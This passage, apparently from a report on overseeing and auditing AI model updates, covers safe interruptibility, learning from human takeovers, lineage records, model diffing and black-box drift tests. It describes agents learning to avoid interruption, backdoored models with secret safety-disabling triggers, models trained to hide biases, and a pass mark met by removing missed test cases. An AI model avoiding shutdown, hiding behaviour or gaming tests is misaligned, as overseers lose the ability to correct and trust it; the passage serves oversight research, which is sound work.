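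In 2021 the FTC reached a settlement requiring Everalbum, whose app stored people's photos, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with those photos. According to the FTC, the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept photos after people deactivated their accounts. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission, and paid $1.5 million. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and the products developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

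These orders are a stronger deterrent than a fine alone, because a company cannot pay and keep what it gained. But they are imprecise when applied to a system that keeps learning. If 2% of the hospital's records turned out to be unlawful, every version trained on them might have to be deleted, along with any other model trained on those versions' outputs. Most of the FTC's orders were settlements, so courts have had little opportunity to decide how many of these later models deletion should cover.

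Deletion also conflicts with rollback. The old versions and data snapshots that a hospital keeps for emergencies contain the records it must remove. A rollback to them could bring the unlawful data back into use, but destroying them may leave the hospital with no earlier version to restore. The practical solution is to retrain a version without those records immediately, test it, and make it the new emergency copy before destroying the old ones. Until it is ready, the fixed points system can serve as the fallback, since it contains no patient data.

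### Whether a learner adapts to being stopped

A system that learns by trial and error may also learn from the external interventions described so far. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked when people can repeatedly interrupt such a system without teaching it to avoid or seek interruption.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains on a trip outside, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time spent walking, a trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the robot earns by sorting. This gives it a reason to stay indoors, although its owners still want the boxes fetched.

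Whether it learns to stay in depends on the learning rule. Two classic rules estimate $Q(s,a)$, the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$. Both move the estimate towards the reward $r$ just received plus the discounted value of the next situation $s'$, but they calculate that value differently:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{taken}})$$

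Q-learning updates its value estimates using the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. If a person takes over the robot's controls and drives it indoors, the estimate for being outside still reflects the box it could have fetched. Sarsa uses the action that followed, even if a person forced it, so interruptions lower the estimate for being outside and the robot adapts to them. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by making a small change to Sarsa so that the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

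The main condition is that the robot must keep trying every action in every situation. If people stopped every trip outside, it would never learn the value of fetching a box. The proof therefore has the probability that a stop command works rise only gradually toward 1. In one of the paper's schedules, that probability at step $t$ is $1 - c/\log t$. With $c = 1$, about 7% of stop commands would still fail after a million steps. That failure rate is too high for an emergency stop, so engineers would make the stop work every time and accept that the robot learns less about situations where people always step in.

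The result also holds only in the long run, and it assumes that the reward is right apart from the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every learning method can be repaired as easily. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups policy-gradient methods with Sarsa, which adapts to interruptions unless someone modifies it. Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, so developers of similar systems should check how their training treats a task that a user or a monitor cut short. Scoring it as an ordinary failure could teach an agent to avoid whatever prompts people to stop it, including honest reports of trouble.

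### Robots that learn from takeovers

Robot developers often want a machine to learn as much as possible from each correction. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence trains a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The robot attempts a task, sometimes while an expert watches and can take over by remote control. A second model then estimates how much each action helped, based on how long the robot still needs to finish and whether it succeeds. During training, every action gets a positive or negative label, and the robot later works with the label set to positive.

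The expert's actions during a takeover always get the positive label, whatever the second model estimates. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but acknowledge that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. Taking over disrupts the task and does little to improve finer points such as speed. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot actions it would not have found alone.

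The full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate when robots made espresso and folded varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These are the company's own results. They reflect both takeovers and the robot's own practice, so they do not show how much the takeovers contributed.

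After each round of data collection, the team retrains from the original general model instead of the latest version to help prevent drift over repeated rounds. Retraining this way also makes a bad correction easier to remove, since staff can delete it from the collected data and train again from a model that was never trained on it.

Newer methods can give a correction even more influence. According to *PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take products apart, some methods prioritise the corrected segments during training. Another method turns each takeover into a comparison that teaches the robot to prefer what the person did.

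### Which corrections should become training data

An operator who takes over from a robot is dealing with one case, but if the takeover enters the training data, it may determine what the robot does in every later case. Suppose the operator of a café robot takes over because a customer is leaning on the counter, and puts the cup on a side table. If the system automatically labels takeovers as positive examples, the robot may learn to put cups on the side table even when the counter is clear. The operator meant only to avoid a spill and may have had no authority to change how the café serves coffee.

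Organisations should log every correction, with the time, the version and the person's reason, because investigators will need this information. They should decide separately whether a correction may also train the system. That decision affects the system's direction, so it belongs to the people who set its goals. A workable default is to keep each correction out of training until a reviewer has marked it as a general lesson, a response to unusual circumstances, or a mistake. Managers of a busy robot fleet could not review every correction, so they could approve routine types in advance and check a random sample.

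An organisation can also learn from an intervention without training the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described how staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. A team that does this should keep some incidents out of training so that they remain a fair test.

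The hospital's score does not plan ahead, so it cannot learn to avoid being switched off. But pausing it still changes its data, because there are no alerts to prompt early treatment. Outcomes from those days help estimate how many patients the alerts normally save. If nobody records when the pause began and ended, the next retraining will mix those days with the rest, and that information will be lost.

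## Auditing how a model has changed

Auditors review past updates to try to establish what changed, who allowed it, and whether the change stayed within its limits. An unrecorded pause would puzzle an auditor trying to work out, a year later, why one month's retraining had produced an odd model.

### What each version's entry should hold

Lineage is the record of which data, code, settings and decisions produced each version. Jiang and colleagues would have it include what changed, when and why, who approved the change, and how it affected later behaviour. For the hospital's score, an auditor could work from an entry like this:

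| Item | What the hospital stores | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | The incumbent at the time, and the weights training started from | Put the update in its place in the sequence |
| Data | Snapshots of the training and test records, with the consent terms then in force | Check the sources against the permitted list |
| Code | Exact versions of the preprocessing, the training program and outside software | Run the update again |
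| Settings | Random seed, labelling rule, alert threshold and any prompts | Find changes made outside the training run |
| Tests | Pass marks with their dates, and the results of every candidate | See whether anyone moved a mark or kept retrying |
| Decision | The approver, the reasons, and the report the approver read | Question the right person |
| Known regressions | Groups of patients the candidate handled worse | Check whether anyone told the nurses |
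| Release | When the version started and stopped, and on which wards | Match a complaint to a version |

The record should include candidate models that failed testing, because a list of only the successful ones would hide repeated tests. For an agent with memory, the company also has to log which notes the software loaded in each session. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the model or a note caused a bad action.

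### Rebuilding one update

Suppose an auditor picks the hospital's September release. The work might go like this:

1. The auditor checks that the training snapshot contains only adult ward records from the past three years, as the envelope requires.
2. An engineer reruns the training with the recorded code, settings and seed.
3. The auditor runs the rebuilt model and the released one on the same few thousand stored patients and compares their scores.
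4. The auditor recalculates the test results and compares them with every limit in the envelope.
5. The auditor reads the approver's reasons beside those results.

In step 3, a small model like the hospital's should match almost exactly. A large network may not, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they batch the work. This noise is large in open-ended chat, but Usama and Qadir found that on multiple-choice questions it altered only 0.71% of one unchanged model's decisions and 0.95% of another's. The auditor should measure this background rate first, because a mismatch above it suggests that the record is incomplete.

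Step 4 can reveal problems that the release report omits. Suppose the report gives September's detection rate as 79%, above the envelope's minimum of 78%. The log contains a test from two days earlier, in which the same candidate caught 770 of 1,000 deteriorating patients, or 77%. Someone then removed 40 patients from the test set as mislabelled. The candidate had missed 30 of them, so its result rose to 760 of 960, or 79%.

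The removal may have been honest, since labels are often wrong. The auditor could ask doctors to judge those 40 patients again without telling them which ones the model missed. The doctors should also judge a random sample of the patients who stayed in the set, because removing mislabeled patients only from among the misses can only raise the model's score.

Some rebuilds can't be exact, because the snapshot no longer holds the records of patients who withdrew consent. The hospital can record the date and number of deletions so the auditor knows how much mismatch to expect.

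### What a tamper-evident log can prove

The people who might be blamed for a bad update often control the records about it. A tamper-evident log makes later edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. Each entry $e_k$ gets a fingerprint $h_k$ that also depends on the one before:

$$h_k = H(h_{k-1},\, e_k)$$

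If someone rewrites the March entry in December, the fingerprints for March and every later month no longer match. An insider with full control of the log could hide the change by recalculating all the fingerprints, so the hospital should send the latest one each month to an outsider, such as a regulator.

The fingerprints do not guarantee that an entry is true, since an approver who only skimmed a report can still log a careful review. A test that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain. Auditors also can't tell from the log whether the recorded model is the one running on the wards, unless the hospital's software checks the fingerprint of the weights whenever it loads them.

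A fingerprint also protects only what went into the file. For example, the fingerprints that Usama and Qadir published before training did not cover how much change they would tolerate outside the declared area. They later had to use a much stricter statistical test because they could have chosen that tolerance afterwards. A hospital should therefore fingerprint its whole test plan, including the pass marks, before training begins.

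### Comparing the versions' answers

An auditor can learn from records how an update happened, but needs the model versions from before and after it to find out what it changed. The simplest way to compare them is to ask both the same fixed set of questions. The results are easy to compare over many years, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

Searching for disagreements between models can uncover a wider range of problems. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a project that used language models to translate software. When the team tried a second model to save money, the two models disagreed, which revealed the first wrong translation that had passed the project's checks. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because models share training data and can make the same mistake. The project stores every model's result on every item, so anyone can look up disagreements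 without running a new experiment.

Usama and Qadir compared the decisions of ten publicly available adaptations of two language models with those of the original models. The adaptations changed 6–14% of the decisions, although accuracy changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. One adaptation to Russian changed 14.1% of decisions on questions in English.

Decisions are most likely to change where the old model was uncertain. When Usama and Qadir trained models on medical or legal questions, decisions in other fields changed 50–60% of the time if the old model was nearly tied between two answers, and 0.1–0.4% of the time if it was very confident. The hospital's auditor would find most changed alerts among patients whose predicted risk was near the 10% threshold. A drop in a patient's predicted risk from 40% to 5% would be rarer and deserve more attention.

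With a chatbot, someone also has to describe what the disagreements have in common. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their software groups questions by topic and collects answers from the old and new versions. For each topic, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, such as "the new version gives more warnings". A second language model then scores new answers by how well they fit the description, without being shown which version wrote them. The software keeps the description only if the scores separate the versions by more than chance would, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

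In a trial, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The software identified the persona in every run, even though the researchers counted only questions on other subjects. The descriptions separated the two versions with an average AUROC of 0.94. Real changes were harder to identify. A Llama model retrained on another model's written reasoning differed detectably from the original on about 108 of 135 topics, but the average AUROC was 0.74. The method can also miss a change if none of the chosen questions reveals it.

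### Looking inside the network

The hospital's auditor can compare the old and new weights side by side, since there are only a few dozen. But a changed weight may have little effect. If pulse and temperature tend to rise together, retraining can shift weight from one to the other and leave nearly every patient's score the same.

Nobody can read billions of weights like this, so researchers look for patterns in how the network has changed. They call this model diffing. One approach compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates while it processes a text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models through 10,000 random web texts before and after extra training. They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

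$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average over texts of } \big(h_j^{\text{new}} - h_j^{\text{old}}\big)$$

Here $h_j$ is the list of activations in the middle layer at token $j$. The web texts were unrelated to the training. The researchers translated this average into related words, and added it to the new model's activations while it wrote. For a model trained to love cats through lists of numbers, the translation produced the word "cat". With the average added, the model wrote about cat coffee when asked for a joke about a barista.

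Researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad aim for 91% of them after asking each pair of models five questions. The best agent without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on the details, with the first earning one of the two highest grades for only 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

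The method works best when every training example concerns the same narrow subject, but an honest developer would seldom train a model that way. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the training's broad aim. General chat training left little or no trace. Developers often mix in old data to prevent forgetting, so this method would probably miss many ordinary updates.

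Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, had more success with mixed data. They compare the score that each version gives every possible next token, and count which tokens the new version favours most often:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{new}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

Here $\ell^v(x)$ is the score of token $v$ after text $x$. About 1,000 texts and 30 positions in each are usually enough. This method detects tokens that have become more likely but are still too unlikely to appear in an answer. It outperformed the activation method in every mixture tested, including those with twice as much ordinary text as special training data.

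Kocher and colleagues also tested the method on a model that other researchers had given 52 hidden biases and then trained to conceal them. In an earlier contest to uncover such biases, some teams had failed after tens of hours of work. The new method found words related to at least a third of the biases in one pass. One bias was a belief that graders reward recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" ranked eighth on the method's list of words. An auditor who sees that word still has to find out what the model does with chocolate. The results also depend on the choice of text, since a bias about colour words in Spanish answers appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

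Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights themselves. They subtract the old table of weights from the new one and split the difference into separate directions, ranked by size:

$$W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{old}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each direction has size $\sigma_i$, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ describe it in the layer's outputs and inputs, respectively. The method takes the 20 largest directions from each of two matrices in every layer. Software then records how strongly ordinary conversations activate each direction and flags any input that activates one outside its usual range.

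They tested this on models with a backdoor, a secret phrase that switches off the safety rules. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93% of the answers that used the phrase, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger included common terms such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which had already widened the usual range.

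Zhong and Raghunathan also used the method to audit three public models, by running a million conversations through each and examining those that activated a direction most or least. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama had two and OLMo one. When they tested the models on requests where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. This kind of audit finds only behaviour that the conversations trigger, so it would miss the backdoor if nobody in the million conversations typed the secret phrase.

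Other work in 2026 tries to make internal differences easier to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) surveys methods that break activations into simpler features and look for features that changed, but notes that it is hard to be sure the extra training caused a particular feature. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a model describe the difference in sentences, but that model learned to read only the original version's activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares models of different designs, which would help when a supplier replaces one model with another. It presents the method as a first step that needs checking by other means. Such checking is sensible for all these methods, since an auditor can use an internal difference to decide which behaviour to test but needs the test result as evidence.

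### Testing through the interface alone

Most customers and outside researchers can't see a supplier's model weights, so they can only send questions and collect answers. Because a chatbot's replies vary at random, one changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed. Auditors have to compare sets of answers from two dates.

A two-sample test does this. One widely used statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, relies on a function $k$ that measures how similar two answers are:

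$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the earlier date, and $y$ and $y'$ are from the later one. If nothing has changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, and the result is zero.

Suppose a customer asks a model the same yes-or-no question 50 times in March and 50 times in June, and it says yes 40 times in March and 30 times in June. Let $k$ be 1 when two answers match and 0 when they differ. The matching rates are 0.68 within March, 0.52 within June and 0.56 between the months, so the statistic is $0.68 + 0.52 - 1.12 = 0.08$. To see whether chance could explain this, the customer shuffles the month labels many times and recalculates the statistic. About one shuffle in 20 gives a result at least as large, which is borderline evidence that the model changed.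 With 200 answers a month and the same percentages, hardly any shuffles would give a result that large.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied this kind of test to commercial services in 2024, using a similarity function for longer texts. With about ten answers per question, the test typically caught a deliberately altered model 77% of the time. They then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. A closed model has no published weights to compare against, so the customer has to save answers in advance, because the supplier may retire the old version.

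Newer tests are cheaper when the service reveals the probabilities behind its answers. Chauvin and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could detect a single step of extra training by repeatedly requesting one token and averaging its log probability. They estimated that this costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Many services don't provide these probabilities, but the customer can still save money by asking questions for which the old model's top answers were almost equally likely, since those answers change most easily.

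All these tests can show that something changed, but they can't identify what. The cause may be new weights, an edited prompt or a server fault like those that affected Claude in 2025. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) presents software that describes how two versions of a model differ. It collects both versions' answers to 1,000 real user requests, uses a language model to find differences, groups them, and checks the resulting descriptions on 500 other requests. This takes 3,000 answers, which would cost $15 at 500 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. The model that judges the answers costs extra.

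Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. A person might like the tables, but a program that expects plain paragraphs could fail on them.

The method failed on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers, so the software reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter replies. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have exposed it. They do not consider such methods sufficient by themselves for a safety audit.

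### The dispute over ChatGPT in 2023

In mid-2023 many people complained that GPT-4 had got worse. An OpenAI executive denied it and suggested that heavy users were noticing faults they had previously missed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou then compared the March and June versions through the interface.

"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In its most quoted result, the March version correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers as prime, and the June version only 2.4%. On 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

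The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that neither result showed a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always says "prime" would score 100% and one that always says "not prime" would score zero, though neither can recognise a prime. They argued that the two versions mostly differed in their default answer. In the programming test, the June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the answer from running as it stood. The test did not show whether the code inside was correct.

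Chen and colleagues repeated the first test on 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. Giving the same answer every time would score 50%, so the June version barely beat that. They attributed part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to an instruction to reason step by step. The balanced set addresses the complaint about the choice of numbers, but the June version might still have shown the old ability with a different prompt.

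Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the first tests could not show GPT-4 had become less capable. The changes still mattered to customers, because a company whose software ran the model's code directly had a broken product in June, even if better instructions could have produced working code. An auditor should separately report how the new version performs with the customer's existing prompts and software and how it performs after reasonable adjustments. If only the first result has fallen, the customer can probably fix the problem. OpenAI extended developers' access to the March versions into 2024, which gave them time to adapt.

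### When the same input gets a different answer

A nurse might notice that readings a model scored at 12% last month now score 7%, and not know why. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where expert users can't say why the current version of a model gives a different output from the previous version for the same input. Explaining today's score doesn't solve this problem, because the nurse needs to know what changed between the versions.

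Ferrario and Hatherley describe several ways this can happen. The information may not exist because nobody kept it, may sit in a technical file that the nurse has no time to open, or may be too abstract to use. Their solution starts with a profile, a list of measurements that define what it means for the system to work properly. The provider then divides the possible results into levels. In their simplest example, accuracy is the only measurement, and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9 separate three levels. A fall below a boundary calls for a response such as reassessment or rollback.

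They prefer steps to a smooth scale so that small fluctuations don't keep triggering reviews. But an accuracy that hovers around 0.9 would still cross the boundary repeatedly. The hospital could lower the score as soon as accuracy falls below the boundary and raise it again only after several good months.

Users also need to know about some changes within a level. Let $m(t_0)$ be the measurements at first release and $m(t_i)$ those after update $i$. The provider tells users about the update if the distance between them exceeds a threshold:

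$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\big) > \epsilon$$

One simple distance adds up the absolute changes. For the hospital, with a threshold of 5 points, this might give:

| | First release | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients caught | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, for dialysis patients only | 76% | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| Patients flagged | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
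| Distance from first release | 0 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Tell the nurses? | | No | Yes | Yes |

Every version stays in the top level if that level requires only that the score catch at least 78% of all patients. Nurses would still hear about the problem with dialysis patients at update 2.

The rule has weaknesses when an organisation applies it literally. If update 4 behaved identically to update 3, its distance would still be 13, and nurses would get another notice even though nothing had changed since update 3. The hospital could measure from the version it last told nurses about and keep the original as the reference for safety. A sum can also be larger for several harmless changes than for one serious change, so each group of patients should have its own limit. None of the three figures shows whether the score now flags different patients, so the profile should include the share of old cases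 whose alert status has changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the stakes with a hypothetical system that advises on stroke care. After a software upgrade to the hospitals' scanners, the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer to a specialist centre more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a doctor who doesn't know about the change keeps a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

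They suggest a short banner naming the affected patients, with details one tap away, a fuller log for auditors, and a record that users acknowledged the notice. That would have helped this doctor. But an acknowledgment proves only that the banner appeared, and managers could use the record to blame a doctor who dismissed the banner during an emergency. The hospital should also check whether staff change how they work after a notice.

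### Fixed versions, change notes and advance notice

Suppliers can also reduce update opacity through the way they release new versions.

| | What the customer gains | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The same model until the customer chooses to switch | Old faults remain, and the supplier will eventually retire it |
| Advance notice | Time to test the new version on the customer's own cases | The customer may lack the staff or data to test it |
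| Change notes | An explanation to consult when something looks odd | They often arrive with the change, and may leave out effects the supplier missed |

A fixed model version is the strongest protection for software that depends on the model, provided the supplier also fixes the system prompt and other settings. It helps most when the old and new versions are both available for a while, because the customer can then run last month's cases through each. Change notes alone would not have helped much with Gemini's tables, which Google had not documented.

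Customers may not be entitled to any of this. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a vendor may replace a product's model after a company has approved the product, and that existing contracts may not provide adequate notice or a right to assess the change. It advises companies to keep every change notice and a record of what they decided about it. For the hospital, these records would be part of the lineage of any system it buys.

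### Who should audit, and with what access

The developer's staff can see everything and should check every update, but they have reasons to overlook their own mistakes. Customers know which changes hurt them, but can usually examine only the model's answers. An independent auditor can combine both kinds of evidence if the developer grants enough access.

The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor who receives only the final test report can check little beyond its calculations. Access to the model's answers can establish that its behaviour changed, and access to its weights and activations can help find changes that ordinary questions don't reveal. To establish who approved an update, what they knew and whether the team had changed the pass mark, the auditor needs the internal records and permission to interview staff.

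The auditor should also choose which updates to examine. The hospital releases twelve a year, so an auditor could rebuild them all. At Cursor's pace there would be about 1,750. If one in 20 had broken its limits, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one:

$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

If the developer picked the sample, such a calculation would not apply. A random sample can still miss a single disastrous update, so the auditor should also include every release that led to a rollback or a burst of complaints.

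### Illinois's annual audits

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US law to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. It covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that train a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main safety section.

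Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it may forbid copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. The report must cover material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

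Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York do not require audits. The firm expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, since accountants may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack experience with formal audits. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

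The Act covers some changes made after release. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the computing threshold, and a developer must publish a new report before it deploys a "substantially modified" version. But the developer itself describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. An auditor can check whether the developer followed its own test, and could criticise weak controls, but the Act sets no minimum standard for that test.

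The subject matter is also narrow. The safety section centres on catastrophic risk, meaning events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It would probably not cover an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The section doesn't mention system prompts or stored memory, or require a lineage record for each version. With one audit a year, a harmful update could also be released and withdrawn long before the next audit.

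A developer could make the audit more useful by writing a measurable trigger into its safety framework. For example, it could promise a new report whenever the current version's decisions differ from those of the last reported version on more than a stated percentage of a fixed set of dangerous requests. The auditor could then rerun the comparison instead of relying on the developer's judgement of what counts as a substantial change.
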